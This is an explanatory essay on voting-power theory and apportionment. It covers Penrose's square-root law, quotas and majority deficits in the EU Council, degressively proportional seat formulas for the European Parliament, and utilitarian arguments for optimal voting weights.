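For the five groups, √ΣN is 10,000 and Σ√N is 18,000, so the formula gives a quota of 77.8%, or 14 of the 18 votes. A proposal then needs A, B and at least one of the other three. A and B are each decisive in 7 of the 16 combinations, and C, D and E in one each. B now has as much power as A, and C has no more power than D, although C has nine times as many members.

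The table compares each group's share of the power with the share that would give everyone equal influence.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for equal influence | 44.4% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Proportional weights, simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square-root weights, 10 of 18 votes | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Square-root weights, 12 of 18 votes | 52.4% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
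| Square-root weights, 14 of 18 votes | 41.2% | 41.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The formula does worse here than a simple majority. The best threshold is 12 votes, which gives everyone in B, C, D and E the same influence and each member of A 37.5% more. But finding it requires counting the combinations, and moving it by one vote in either direction makes influence less equal; at 11 votes, D and E have no power.

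Machover suggests that a council needs at least about 15 members for weights and a quota to reliably produce the powers that Penrose's law requires. Słomczyński and Życzkowski say their formula works when each group's population is small compared with the total, but A has 64% of it. With only a few groups, a computer can quickly list every combination, but there may be no weights and quota that give the desired result.

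### Keeping the council close to the majority

Another argument for square-root weights works for five groups as well as for fifty. It starts from the aim that a council should rarely overrule a majority of the people, and then only by small margins.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński show how a council can fail at this. Suppose 30 million Italians support a proposal and 29 million oppose it, all 43 million Spaniards oppose it, and most of Malta's population of less than half a million supports it. If ministers' votes are weighted by population, Italy's minister votes for the proposal with the weight of all 59 million Italians, although supporters outnumber opponents there by only one million. Italy and Malta together then outvote Spain, even though about 72 million people oppose the proposal and only about 30 million support it.

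Felsenthal and Machover (1999), in *Minimizing the mean majority deficit*, study the majority deficit. When a council decides against the majority of the people, the deficit is the number who disagree with the decision minus the number who agree. Otherwise it is zero. They proved that the voting rule with the smallest average deficit also gives citizens the most influence in total.

Under Penrose's assumptions, that rule is a simple majority in the council with weights proportional to the square root of population. *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems* notes that this second square-root rule holds however the population is divided into groups. Unlike Penrose's law, which concerns voting power, it concerns the weights themselves, so nobody has to find a quota that makes power proportional to weight.

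The square root arises here because a representative's vote should count for the net number of people behind it. *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch, 2007) proves the closely related result that the council's tally stays as close as possible to the popular vote when each group's weight is the expected gap between its majority and its minority. If n people vote at random, that gap averages about √(2n/π). This is about 800 people in a group of one million and about 6,400 in a group of 64 million, again a ratio of 1 to 8.

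For the five groups, the average deficit is about 700 people with square-root weights and a simple majority, about 800 with proportional weights, and about 1,300 if each group has one vote. With square-root weights, raising the threshold from 10 votes to 12 makes influence more equal but increases the deficit from about 700 to about 900. The simple majority is therefore the better choice if following the majority matters most, and 12 is better if equal influence matters most.

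### A constitution for people who toss coins

These deficits are tiny for a population of 100 million, because voters who toss coins split almost evenly. The average gap between yes and no would be about 8,000 votes, far less than in most national referendums. The economist Max Albert argued in 2003 that a theory that starts from coin-tossing voters can neither predict nor explain real politics, and that this assumption is itself arbitrary.

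Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, reply that the theory is mainly a tool for designing rules. They think people designing a constitution should judge it from behind a "veil of ignorance", leaving aside what they know about voters' interests and alliances. When European governments gave France and Italy equal weights, they were equalising the part of each country's influence that comes from the rule itself, not trying to make the two countries equally persuasive. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which does not guarantee that everyone will do equally well.

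This is a good answer to the complaint that real people do not toss coins, but it doesn't explain why ignorance should take that form. Kirsch can justify half of the assumption by supposing that the proposals are random and the voters are not. Anyone who would vote for a proposal would vote against its opposite, so if both are equally likely to come up, each voter is as likely to say yes as no. But this gives no reason to think that people in the same country vote independently, and Kirsch doubts that they do.

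Albert pointed out that one could just as well treat every possible number of yes votes as equally likely. The number of yes votes among the other n − 1 people can take n values, from 0 to n − 1, so the chance of a tie would be 1/n. Equal influence would then require power proportional to population, so the fair size exponent would be 1 instead of 1/2 merely because of a different way of expressing ignorance.

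Felsenthal and Machover think Albert's version is a mistake. Among 20 voters, there is one way for everyone to vote yes but 184,756 ways for exactly ten to do so. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would be foolish to bet on these two results at the same odds. They should instead treat each way of voting as equally likely, which again amounts to assuming that each voter tosses a fair coin.

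That seems right for someone who knows nothing, but people writing a constitution can expect the citizens of one country to lean the same way on many questions, even without knowing which way. Albert's assumption is a crude way of allowing for this. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that the law weakens when people vote alike. In a country whose citizens always agreed, each person's influence on the country's vote would be proportional to 1/n. The two researchers still assume independence, because patterns of agreement vary by issue and over time and are hard to model.

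Grimmett calls the assumptions fragile but proposes no better rule. Evidence from real elections also counts against the assumption that voters decide independently. The veil of ignorance therefore supports the square-root rule only if a constitution should ignore that evidence on principle.

### Sweden, Poland and "Square Root or Death!"

Several international bodies have used square-root voting, including the International Genetics Federation and the World Federalist Movement. Governments have been less willing to use it. Machover and Felsenthal proposed the rule for the EU Council in a 1997 paper, which was, as far as Machover knows, the first in an academic journal to do so.

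Before the Nice summit of December 2000, Sweden proposed voting weights roughly proportional to the square root of population. Machover writes that the Swedish government saw the square root as a convenient way to keep giving larger countries more votes, but fewer per head, and was not trying to apply Penrose's law. The plan's quota of 71.57% was also too high for voting power to follow weight closely. Few governments supported the plan, and the summit agreed on negotiated weights instead.

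Poland stood to lose from replacing those weights with the double majority in the proposed constitution. Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated that the double majority would have given Germany 11.9% of the voting power in a Council of 27 and Poland 5.9%. The Jagiellonian Compromise would have given Germany 9.5% and Poland 6.5%.

When governments met in Brussels in June 2007 to agree on a new treaty, Poland demanded square-root voting weights. Its officials' battle cry was "Square Root or Death!", according to The Irish Times' *Merkel determined to overcome Polish resistance on voting*. German Chancellor Angela Merkel was in charge of the agenda, and DW reported that the agenda left no room even to discuss the Polish plan.

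Poland's position was more flexible than the slogan suggested. Just before the summit, its officials said the square root was negotiable as long as governments discussed the voting rules (EUobserver's *Polen*). After 36 hours of talks, Poland dropped the proposal and won the right to keep the Nice system until 2017 (Rettman, *Poolse tweeling beschuldigd van slechte smaak in Brussel*). Under the final treaty, the double majority took effect in 2014, but any government could ask for a vote under the old rules until 2017.

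The prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, said that the square root would have been better for Poland than the double majority but that this result was better still (The Irish Times' *Mixed reaction to Polish tactics and results*). His remark suggests that equal influence for every European was not Poland's main aim. Mach (2007), in *Polish nationalism, history, and the EU membership*, writes that the delegation went to Brussels to defend the relatively strong position Poland had held since Nice.

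Poland was also almost alone, although many other countries stood to benefit. Machover notes that switching from the double majority to the square root would have helped all medium-sized countries, and most of all those with about 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium. By Słomczyński and Życzkowski's figures, Greece's share of power would have risen by about 21% and Poland's by only about 10%. Donald Tusk, who led the Polish opposition and had backed the government's demand, said afterwards that Poland had to learn to build coalitions.

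The proposal had other weaknesses. Machover thinks most people could understand the weights, since they remember square roots from school, but that the quota formula would baffle almost everyone, including the officials who had to negotiate it. Governments also care more about the power to block decisions than the power to pass them. The four largest countries wanted to be able to block a decision together, which would have required a quota of about 67% under square-root weights. Influence is still nearly equal at that quota, so Machover advises supporters of the square root not to insist on an exact one.

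*Commentaar*, an opinion piece about the summit, argues that the double majority already gives every country one vote regardless of size, so square-root weights would correct for size a second time. The objection is fair against adding square-root weights to a count of countries, but the Jagiellonian Compromise has no such count.

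## Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament

Penrose's argument for the square root assumes that each country casts a single vote in the council. Members of the European Parliament vote as individuals, usually with their party, so members from the same country often vote differently. Small countries still get more seats per head, under a rule called degressive proportionality. A larger country has at least as many seats as a smaller one, but each of its members represents more people.

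### The treaty rule and the problem of rounding

Article 14(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires seats to be degressively proportional. Each country must have between 6 and 96 seats, and Parliament may have at most 750 members plus its president.

The treaty leaves "degressively proportional" undefined. Parliament tried to define it in 2007, but Grimmett, Pukelsheim and colleagues (2017), in *The Composition of the European Parliament*, note that its definition could lead to a contradiction. The European Council, where the heads of the national governments meet, adopted a workable version in 2013 and has kept it since. In the decision that the European Council (2023) adopted for the current Parliament, if country i has more people than country j, then

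Nᵢ/sᵢ > Nⱼ/sⱼ,

where N is a country's population and s is its number of seats before rounding to a whole number. The larger country must also have the greater entitlement to seats.

The test for degressive proportionality applies before rounding because rounding can reverse which of two similarly sized countries has more people per seat. Sweden has about 105,000 more people than Portugal. One formula in *Power Compromise* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett 2024) entitles Sweden to 21.1 seats and Portugal to 20.96. Sweden then has about 499,700 people per seat and Portugal about 498,000, so the larger country has more, as the rule requires. But the formula rounds these up to 22 and 21 seats, which leaves about 479,000 people per seat in Sweden and 497,000 in Portugal.

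If the test applied to whole seats, a country with 22 seats would need at least 4.8% more people than a country with 21. Czechia, Sweden, Portugal and Greece have populations within 2.5% of one another, so they would need the same number of seats, even if that made it hard to reach the right total.

Testing before rounding avoids this problem but makes the rule hard to enforce. The European Council publishes only whole numbers of seats, without populations. Pukelsheim and Grimmett point out that nobody can therefore tell from its decisions whether an allocation is degressive.

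### The 2024–2029 allocation

The current Parliament has 720 seats. When the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, it gave up 73 seats. The remaining countries shared 27 of them and kept 46 in reserve (Subotić and Dimitrov, 2026, *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament*). In 2023 the European Council used 15 of the reserved seats to give twelve countries one or two more each.

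Germany has the maximum of 96 seats, followed by France with 81, Italy with 76, Spain with 61 and Poland with 53. Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus have the minimum of 6 each. On 2023 population figures, each German member represents about 867,000 people and each Maltese member about 87,000, so a resident of Malta has about ten times the weight of a resident of Germany.

No single power of population describes the whole allocation of seats in the European Parliament. Germany has 160 times Malta's population and 16 times as many seats. If seats followed the square root of population, it would have about 12.6 times as many. The allocation is closer to proportional among the larger countries. Germany has 7.2 times Belgium's population and 4.4 times as many seats, while the square root would give it 2.7 times as many.

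Although governments negotiated these seat numbers, they are degressive even after rounding. Each country's 2023 population divided by its whole number of seats falls with each step down in population, from Germany to Malta.

### Formulas that could replace negotiation

In January 2011 Parliament's constitutional affairs committee convened a group of scholars in Cambridge to find a permanent formula. They unanimously recommended what became known as the Cambridge Compromise. Pukelsheim and Grimmett apply it to a Parliament of 720 by giving each country five base seats, plus one for every 754,000 people or part of that number, up to the maximum of 96. If ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, a country with N people gets

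min(96, ⌈5 + N/754,000⌉).

Malta's total is 5.7, which rounds up to 6. Germany's is 115.3, so the cap cuts it to 96. The divisor of 754,000 is a number that makes the seats add up to 720.

This base-plus-proportional rule gives each country five seats plus a number proportional to its population, up to a cap. Before rounding, and below the cap, it is degressive because a larger country spreads its five base seats over more people.

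The cap creates a problem among the largest countries, because France would get 95 seats, only one fewer than Germany, which has over 15 million more people. Compared with the present allocation, France would gain 14 seats, Italy 9 and Spain 7. Most medium-sized countries would lose two or three. In all, 33 seats would move from one country to another.

The Power Compromise reduces this crowding near the maximum by shrinking large populations before dividing them. For the current Parliament, a country gets

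⌈4 + N^0.8095/28,321⌉.

The formula raises a country's population to the power 0.8095, divides the result by 28,321, adds four and rounds up. Malta's population of 520,971 becomes 42,439 after the first step and 1.5 after the second. Adding four gives 5.5, which rounds up to 6 seats. Germany's population of 83,203,320 becomes 2,578,421 and then 91.04. Adding four gives 95.04, which rounds up to 96 seats. The formula would move only seven seats from the present allocation.

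Pukelsheim and Grimmett choose the smallest exponent that still gives Germany 96 seats, and it has no independent justification. When Grimmett and colleagues applied the same method in 2017 to 28 countries, 751 seats and a base of five, the exponent was 0.93. If Germany had had five million fewer people, the exponent would have been 1, and the method would have been the same as the Cambridge Compromise. A developer who borrowed 0.8095 would therefore be using a number that results from the EU's seat limits and Germany's population.

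Pukelsheim and Grimmett admit that the adjusted units have no reasonable interpretation. The calculation turns Malta's population into 8% as many units and Germany's into 3%, but this does not mean that it counts 8% of each Maltese person. The outcome can also depend on very few people. Slovakia's entitlement before rounding is 14.0004 seats and Austria's is 18.9996. If Slovakia had about 450 fewer people and the exponent and base stayed the same, one of its seats would go to Austria. Every rounding method has such thresholds, but they are harder to defend when the units have no reasonable interpretation.

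Victoriano Ramírez González, a mathematician at the University of Granada, proposed another formula, the FPS method. It divides a fixed share F of the seats equally, a share P in proportion to population, and the rest in proportion to the square root of population. For the current Parliament he sets F at 10% and P at 50%, which leaves 40% for the square root. In a Parliament of 720, the formula before rounding is therefore

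72/27 + 360 × N/ΣN + 288 × √N/Σ√N.

The table compares the formulas for six countries. The proportional and FPS columns show entitlements before rounding and before the treaty's limits apply.

| Country | Population (millions) | Seats, 2024–2029 | Proportional | Cambridge | Power | FPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.2 | 96 | 133.9 | 96 | 96 | 98.4 |
| France | 67.8 | 81 | 109.1 | 95 | 82 | 83.2 |
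| Poland | 37.7 | 53 | 60.6 | 55 | 52 | 52.3 |
| Austria | 9.0 | 20 | 14.4 | 17 | 19 | 19.3 |
| Ireland | 5.1 | 14 | 8.1 | 12 | 14 | 13.8 |
| Malta | 0.5 | 6 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 5.4 |

With the same two settings, the FPS method also comes close to the allocations that governments agreed for the elections from 2004 to 2019. This might make the method easier to adopt, since few countries would lose many seats. But the similarity doesn't show that the allocation is fair, because any unfairness in the past agreements would carry over.

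### Solidarity and room for parties

In its 2007 resolution, Parliament presented degressive proportionality as an expression of solidarity, in which the more populous countries agree to have fewer seats than their populations would justify so that the less populous ones can be better represented. The large countries' consent is therefore part of the justification, but the justification includes no reason for them to agree and no way to decide how much they should give up.

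Supporters also argue that each country should have enough seats to represent its main parties. Under strict proportionality, Malta would be entitled to less than one seat, and a single member can't represent both a government and its opposition. Montenegro, which hopes to join the EU, has about 630,000 people. Subotić and Dimitrov project that if it had six seats, divided among its parties in proportion to their seats in the national parliament, five parties would have at least one. With only one seat, the largest party would presumably take it, although it holds just 20 of the 81 seats in the national parliament.

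The need to represent a country's main parties is a good argument for a minimum number of seats, but a weak one for giving extra seats to countries above that minimum. Austria, with nine million people, has 20 seats. Strict proportionality would give it about 14, which is plenty for its main parties. The extra seats require another reason, such as diminishing returns from each additional seat.

Grimmett and colleagues interpret the Cambridge Compromise in legal terms, with the base seats representing each country's citizens as a body and the remaining seats representing citizens as individuals. They think the Power Compromise is harder to justify this way because it replaces people with adjusted units. In their view, it gives up some of the treaty's commitment to representing citizens directly in order to be more degressive.

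### The German court's objection

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court raised the best-known objection in its June 2009 ruling on the Lisbon Treaty. The judges observed that a vote in a small country could weigh about twelve times as much as a vote in a large one. In their view, federal states generally accept such differences only in a second chamber, such as a senate, and not in the chamber that represents the people. They concluded that the European Parliament did not represent a single European people on equal terms.

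The European Parliament can fairly be compared with the US House, its counterpart in another federation. Every US state has at least one House seat, and at the 2020 census the most favoured state had a little under twice as many seats per head as the least favoured. In the European Parliament, the most favoured member state has ten times as many seats per head as the least favoured.

The court nevertheless upheld the treaty. It described degressive proportionality as a compromise between the equality of states in international law and the equality of voters within a state. Because voters are not equally represented, it reasoned, a majority in Parliament cannot by itself give EU decisions enough democratic authority, so national parliaments must keep substantial powers. The objection therefore limits how much the European Parliament can decide alone, but does not require seats to be proportional.

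One reply is that Parliament should not be judged in isolation. The European Council's 2023 decision places the seat rule in the context of the EU's other institutions, including voting in the Council. The population test in the Council's double majority gives large countries back some of the influence they give up in Parliament, but the other test, which counts each country equally, helps the smallest. The reply is therefore stronger for the balance between Germany and a medium-sized country than for that between Germany and Malta.

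Manuel Müller's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024), written for the European Parliament, proposes a way to answer the objection without making national seats proportional. Under this method, called proportional completion, each country keeps a quota of seats. The quotas can be strongly degressive, for example by following the square root of population. Parliament also has EU-wide seats, which go to parties so that each party's share of all seats matches its share of votes across the Union.

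Suppose a large country has 8 million voters and 8 seats, and a small one has 1 million voters and 4 seats. Party X wins 75% of the vote in the large country and 25% in the small one, and party Y wins the rest. X has 6.25 million of the 9 million votes, or 69%. But it wins only 7 of the 12 national seats, or 58%, because a larger share of Y's voters live in the small country, which has more seats per voter. If there are four EU-wide seats, X gets all of them. It then has 11 of 16 seats, or 69%, and Y has 5.

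The small country still has a third of the national seats, but its voters no longer have extra influence over which party leads. This answers the objection if voters mainly want their party to win. It is a weaker answer for voters who want more members from their own country, since Germans would still have fewer national seats per head than the Maltese. The arrangement also requires a change in electoral law. Parliament asked for an EU-wide constituency in 2022, and governments were still discussing its proposal in 2026.

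### Why governments still bargain

Many allocations satisfy the treaty's definition, and the choice among them determines which countries gain. Parliament proposes an allocation, the European Council must approve it unanimously, and Parliament must then consent. Austria and Hungary would each lose three seats under the Cambridge Compromise, and either country could veto the plan. Even under the Power Compromise, Italy would lose two seats and five other countries would lose one each.

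The easiest way to overcome such vetoes is to add seats until no country loses any. In 2017 Grimmett and colleagues calculated that, without the UK, Parliament would need at least 723 seats for the Power Compromise to leave every country with at least as many as it had in 2014. The seats the UK gave up made it possible to avoid cuts in the last two allocations.

During the 2023 negotiations, Parliament proposed 716 seats in June and left the over-represented countries' seats unchanged. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament recommends a 716-seat chamber for 2024-2029 legislature*, Parliament rejected amendments that would have given Belgium 22 seats and France 83. In September, the European Council raised the total to 720, giving Belgium the 22 seats Parliament had refused and France 81.

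Cuts are possible when the treaty leaves no alternative. After Croatia joined in 2013, Parliament had more seats than the treaty allowed. Germany had to come down to 96 seats, twelve other countries lost one each, and none gained any. This arrangement may have made the cuts easier to accept.

In a draft report (European Parliament, 2024), the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee attributed the bargaining to every country's wish to minimise losses and maximise gains, and warned that using up the reserve could not continue indefinitely. It also recorded criticism that the Cambridge Compromise neglects medium-sized countries. Grimmett and colleagues had recommended pairing that formula with the Jagiellonian Compromise in the Council, which would have helped those countries, but governments never pursued such a reform.

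### A formula due by the end of 2026

In its 2013 decision, the European Council called for a permanent method of allocating seats to be proposed by the end of 2016. A workshop compared the formulas in January 2017, but the next allocation was again a political deal. In its 2023 decision, the European Council asked Parliament to propose an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" method by the end of 2026.

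That date appears in the decision's introductory recitals, not in its binding articles, so missing it would have no obvious penalty. A separate article requires Parliament to propose the actual seat allocation for 2029–2034, if possible by the end of 2027. Parliament could meet that obligation with another negotiated list.

The January 2024 draft report by Ana Collado Jiménez and Niklas Nienaß came closest to a method. They favoured combining base seats, proportional seats and seats based on the square root of population, as the FPS method does, but the draft had only the word "placeholder" where the formula should have appeared. Some members proposed amendments in favour of the Power Compromise. Several months after the June 2024 election, Parltrack's *2023/2104(INL) Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* still listed the file as awaiting a committee decision.

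The draft would have delayed the formula by a full term, perhaps to make it easier for members to vote for a rule that might reduce their own countries' seats. If Parliament adopted the same clause now, the formula would first apply in 2034. The draft would also have committed Parliament to reject any allocation that departed from the formula.

Parliament's resolution *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (October 2025) called for prioritizing work on a permanent mechanism for allocating seats and for considering those seats together with voting in the Council. Linking the two could allow a country that loses seats to gain votes, but it also gives governments more to disagree about, and changing the Council's voting rules would require a new treaty.

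The constitutional affairs committee held no recorded vote on a permanent method between then and 18 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Votes*. In May, the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on the institutional consequences* described the committee as still reflecting on a system. Parliament does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026, with less than four weeks left.

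### What enlargement would do to the seats

Enlargement will make the next allocation harder. Subotić and Dimitrov estimate how many seats six Western Balkan countries would receive if they all joined the EU at once, by comparing each with current members of similar size. Serbia would get 17 seats, Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina 11 each, North Macedonia 9, Kosovo 8 and Montenegro 6. These 62 seats would bring Parliament to 782, 31 above the treaty's limit.

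If the countries joined before the 2029 election, their accession treaties could allow Parliament to exceed the limit until then. The EU did this when Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007, and again when Croatia joined. The 2007 accession raised the total to 785 seats, when the limit was 732. The two countries most likely to join soon, Montenegro and Albania, would need only 17 seats, which fit within the current limit.

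From 2029, admitting all six countries would require cutting current members' seats. In an allocation that Subotić and Dimitrov constructed by hand as a thought experiment, the newcomers get 59 seats and existing members lose 28. France, Italy, Spain and Poland lose three each, and Germany, Romania and the Netherlands lose two each. The allocation would need some correction, because Sweden drops to 20 seats while Hungary, which has fewer people, keeps 21.

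The six countries would have about 3.6% of the enlarged Union's population and 7.9% of its seats. Fixed base seats also take up more of the total as membership grows, leaving a smaller share to distribute by population. The Cambridge Compromise gives each country five base seats, which would take up 19% of a 720-seat Parliament with 27 countries and 22% of a 751-seat Parliament with 33.

Ukraine had slightly more people than Poland before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, though it has fewer now and the exact number is uncertain. If it received Poland's 53 seats, Parliament would have 773 members before any Balkan country joined, and 835 with all six. In October 2026 the European Commission concluded that the EU could take in new members under its existing treaties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026).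 If governments keep the limit of 751, most of the seats for these seven countries would have to come from existing members.

A formula would determine these cuts automatically, but its results could change considerably when countries join or leave. Pukelsheim and Grimmett note that if Ukraine joined and the UK returned, no country would qualify for 96 seats. The cap would then have no effect, the exponent in the Power Compromise would rise to 1, and seats above the base would be proportional to population.

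## Diminishing returns as an argument for extra weight per head

*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2013) offers a reason for giving a medium-sized country like Austria more seats in the European Parliament than it needs to represent its parties. The paper assumes that people care how often collective decisions go their way, and that each further success is worth less to someone who already wins often. People in large groups usually win more often than people in small ones. A rule that aims for the greatest total satisfaction should then let small groups win a little more often, because their members gain more from each success.

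This argument is ordinary utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility and counts each person once. It doesn't depend on a treaty or on the equality of states, so it could in principle apply to groups that have neither.

### Two groups that disagree half the time

Suppose a union has one group of 3 million people and one of 2 million. They vote on a long series of yes-or-no proposals, everyone in a group wants the same thing, and the groups disagree half the time. With proportional weights, the larger group wins every disagreement, so its members get their way on every proposal. Members of the smaller group get their way only on the half on which both groups agree.

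Let p be how often a person gets their way, and suppose their utility is the natural logarithm of p. Going from 50% to 60% then adds 0.18 to a person's utility, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.11. If the smaller group wins a share q of the disagreements, total utility (in millions) is

2 ln((1 + q)/2) + 3 ln((2 − q)/2).

This is highest when 2/(1 + q) = 3/(2 − q), which gives q = 1/5, so the smaller group should win one disagreement in five. Its members then get their way 60% of the time, and members of the larger group get theirs 90% of the time. The average number of people who like a decision falls from 4 million to 3.9 million, but the smaller group's gain in utility (0.36) outweighs the larger group's loss (0.32).

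One in five disagreements is still well below the smaller group's 40% share of the population. It is generous only compared with majority rule, under which the smaller group wins none. Letting each group win half the disagreements would produce less total utility than majority rule. With logarithmic utility, a group less than half the size of the larger one should never win a disagreement.

Koriyama and Laslier (2011), in an early draft of *Optimal Apportionment*, use a similar two-country example and explain that a union could share out decisions without choosing at random, by having its members take turns in the presidency for terms of different lengths. With many countries, taking turns is unnecessary because alliances shift from one question to the next and weighted voting lets the small countries win sometimes.

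### The condition for the best weights

Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) extend the argument to any number of groups in a December version of the article. Each group leans towards yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others, and each member is more likely than not to share the group's leaning. Each of a group's n members gets their way with frequency π and has utility ψ(π), which rises with π at a diminishing rate. The best voting rule maximises the sum of n × ψ(π) over all groups.

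If a rule passes proposals whenever a particular set of groups is in favour and the rest are against, the supporters get their way slightly more often in the long run and the opponents slightly less. For a group of n members that gets its way with frequency π, a small increase in that frequency is worth ψ′(π) per unit to each member, where ψ′ is the slope of the utility curve. Passing the proposal is therefore better when the sum of n × ψ′(π) over the supporting groups exceeds the sum over the opposing groups.

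That comparison is itself a weighted vote. The best rule gives each group a weight proportional to

n × ψ′(π)

and passes a proposal that has more than half the total weight. Koriyama and colleagues also prove that under the best rule a larger group gets its way at least as often as a smaller one. Since the curve flattens, the slope is no steeper for members of the larger group, so their weight per head is no higher. This is degressive proportionality.

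If utility is a straight line, the slope is the same for everybody, and the best weights are proportional to group size. If only the worst-off person matters, the best weights are equal for all groups. Every other curve gives weights between these two.

The formula is circular, because the frequencies depend on the weights. The solution is a set of weights whose resulting frequencies give the same weights when put back into the formula. Macé and Treibich (2012), in *Computing the optimal weights in a utilitarian model of apportionment*, developed an iterative algorithm for finding it.

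If groups A to E have 64, 25, 9, 1 and 1 million members, and the members of each group agree with one another, logarithmic utility gives A exactly half the weight, B 34.7%, C 12.5%, and D and E 1.4% each. When all four other groups oppose A, the vote is tied and a lottery decides, which A loses 64% of the time. A wins every other vote. Members of A therefore get their way on 96% of proposals, and members of the other groups on 54%. A member of D has about 1.8 times the weight of a member of A, compared with 8 times under square-root weights.

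### Results for the European Union

An earlier version of *Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, February 2012) calculated the best weights for the 27 countries then in the EU, expressed as shares of a 751-seat Parliament. It assumed that everyone in a country agrees and tried two utility curves, ln p and the more sharply curved 1 − 1/p. The 2011 draft had used a third, ln(p − ½). The table compares the results with strictly proportional seats and with the allocation under the Lisbon Treaty.

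| Country | Population (millions) | Proportional | ln p | 1 − 1/p | ln(p − ½) | Lisbon seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82.4 | 125.6 | 108.8 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 96 |
| France | 62.9 | 95.8 | 88.8 | 82.3 | 63.4 | 74 |
| Poland | 38.2 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 48.5 | 51 |
| Austria | 8.3 | 12.6 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 19 |
| Ireland | 4.2 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 15.7 | 12 |
| Malta | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 6 |

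Under either of the 2012 curves, Malta should have less than one seat. Between Malta and Germany, the weights grow roughly as population to the power 0.93 for ln p and 0.88 for 1 − 1/p, which is much closer to proportional than to the square root. Under ln p, Germans would get their way 71% of the time and the Maltese 50.1%, barely more than if Malta had no vote.

The extra weight also goes to different countries than it does in the real Parliament. Under ln p, Austria, Ireland and Malta all have between 1.8 and 1.9 seats per million people, compared with 1.3 for Germany. The smallest countries gain almost nothing relative to medium-sized ones, because both groups win only slightly more than half the time. Most of the redistributed weight comes from the few largest countries. This gives little support for a fixed base of seats, which helps Malta far more than Austria.

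These two curves cannot produce strong degressivity, whatever the populations are. The share of decisions a person agrees with, p, runs only from 50%, which people with no influence reach by luck, to 100%. Under ln p, the slope at 50% is twice the slope at 100%, so the curve can justify giving a member of the smallest group at most twice the weight of a member of the largest. Under 1 − 1/p, the limit is four times. By comparison, the Lisbon allocation gave a Maltese resident nearly 13 times the weight of a German.

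The third curve has no such limit, because it measures success from 50% upwards, so utility falls without bound as a group's influence approaches zero. The resulting weights grow roughly as population to the power 0.51, which is very close to the square root.

The choice between the curves largely depends on whether getting the decision one wants by luck should count. It should if people care about living under policies they like, since a good law is just as useful to someone who had no say in it. If they care about having influence, ln(p − ½) is more plausible, but the argument is then close to Penrose's concern with voting power and less about satisfaction.

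### Compared with equal influence

Penrose aims for equality, whereas Koriyama and colleagues accept large differences in how often people win if removing those differences would lose more utility than it gained. The exponent on group size also varies in their scheme, depending on the utility curve and the sizes of all the groups.

The argument from diminishing returns also doesn't require voters to decide independently, as if by tossing coins, so people within a group may think alike. With linear utility, by contrast, the square root is the best rule only if members' opinions are independent, and even a slight tendency to agree makes the best weights proportional. But the model still assumes that each group leans towards yes or no at random, independently of the other groups.

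Because the best quota is one half, the same weights are optimal whether a group casts one vote or sends several representatives who split in the same proportions as its members. Unlike Penrose's argument, this one can therefore apply to the European Parliament.

### Diminishing returns from seats

People might instead get less from each additional representative. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (Brill, Laslier and Skowron, 2016) studies elections in which voters approve any number of candidates and the rule chooses the committee with the highest total satisfaction. Each elected member a voter approves of adds to that voter's satisfaction, by an amount that can depend on how many the voter already has. If each voter approves only their own group's candidates, the next seat always goes to the group with the highest total when its number of voters is multiplied by the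 value of one more seat to each of them.

If a group's successive seats are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the allocation is close to proportional. If they are worth 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, every group gets at least its square-root share, rounded down. With 18 seats, groups A to E would get 12, 5, 1, 0 and 0 under the first sequence and 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1 under the second. Another sequence reproduces the Cambridge Compromise by giving each group's fifth seat an extremely high value, which guarantees every group at least five seats.

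Diminishing returns from seats are not enough to justify degressive seat allocation. In the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, a second seat is worth half as much as the first, yet the resulting allocation is proportional. Small groups get more than their proportional share only if the value of each further seat falls faster than that. Brill and colleagues show that the sequence 1, 1/4, 1/9 gives seats in proportion to the square root of group size, but their result is not evidence that voters value representatives that way.

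According to Koriyama and colleagues, Theil and Schrage had used the same arithmetic in 1977. They assumed that a citizen's chance of finding "a willing ear" is proportional to the country's weight w, so the number of attempts per success is proportional to 1/w. Minimising the average of 1/w over all citizens gives square-root weights, while minimising the average of 1/w² would give cube-root weights.

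Even when a committee's seats are proportional, voters' satisfaction with its decisions can also be far from proportional. *Phragmén Rules for Degressive and Regressive Proportionality* (Jaworski and Skowron, 2022) gives the example of a group with 60% of the voters and 60% of the seats, which could win almost every majority vote. The paper proposes election rules in which voters earn virtual money and spend it on candidates they approve of. If voters earn more slowly after each purchase, small groups get more than a proportional share of seats. A bias toward large groups may suit a panel choosing research grants, which should cover different disciplines but mainly fund projects with wide support.

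### Is each success worth less?

The case for a flattening curve rests mostly on intuition and standard economics. Koriyama and Laslier suggest that people would accept a fall from 100% to 95% more easily than one from 60% to 55%. The 2012 versions add a derivation in which every success pays a dollar and each extra dollar is worth less than the last, so utility must flatten as successes become more frequent. The derivation is valid, but a few dollars barely change what the next dollar is worth to most people, so the curve would bend noticeably only if the decisions together had large effects on people's lives.

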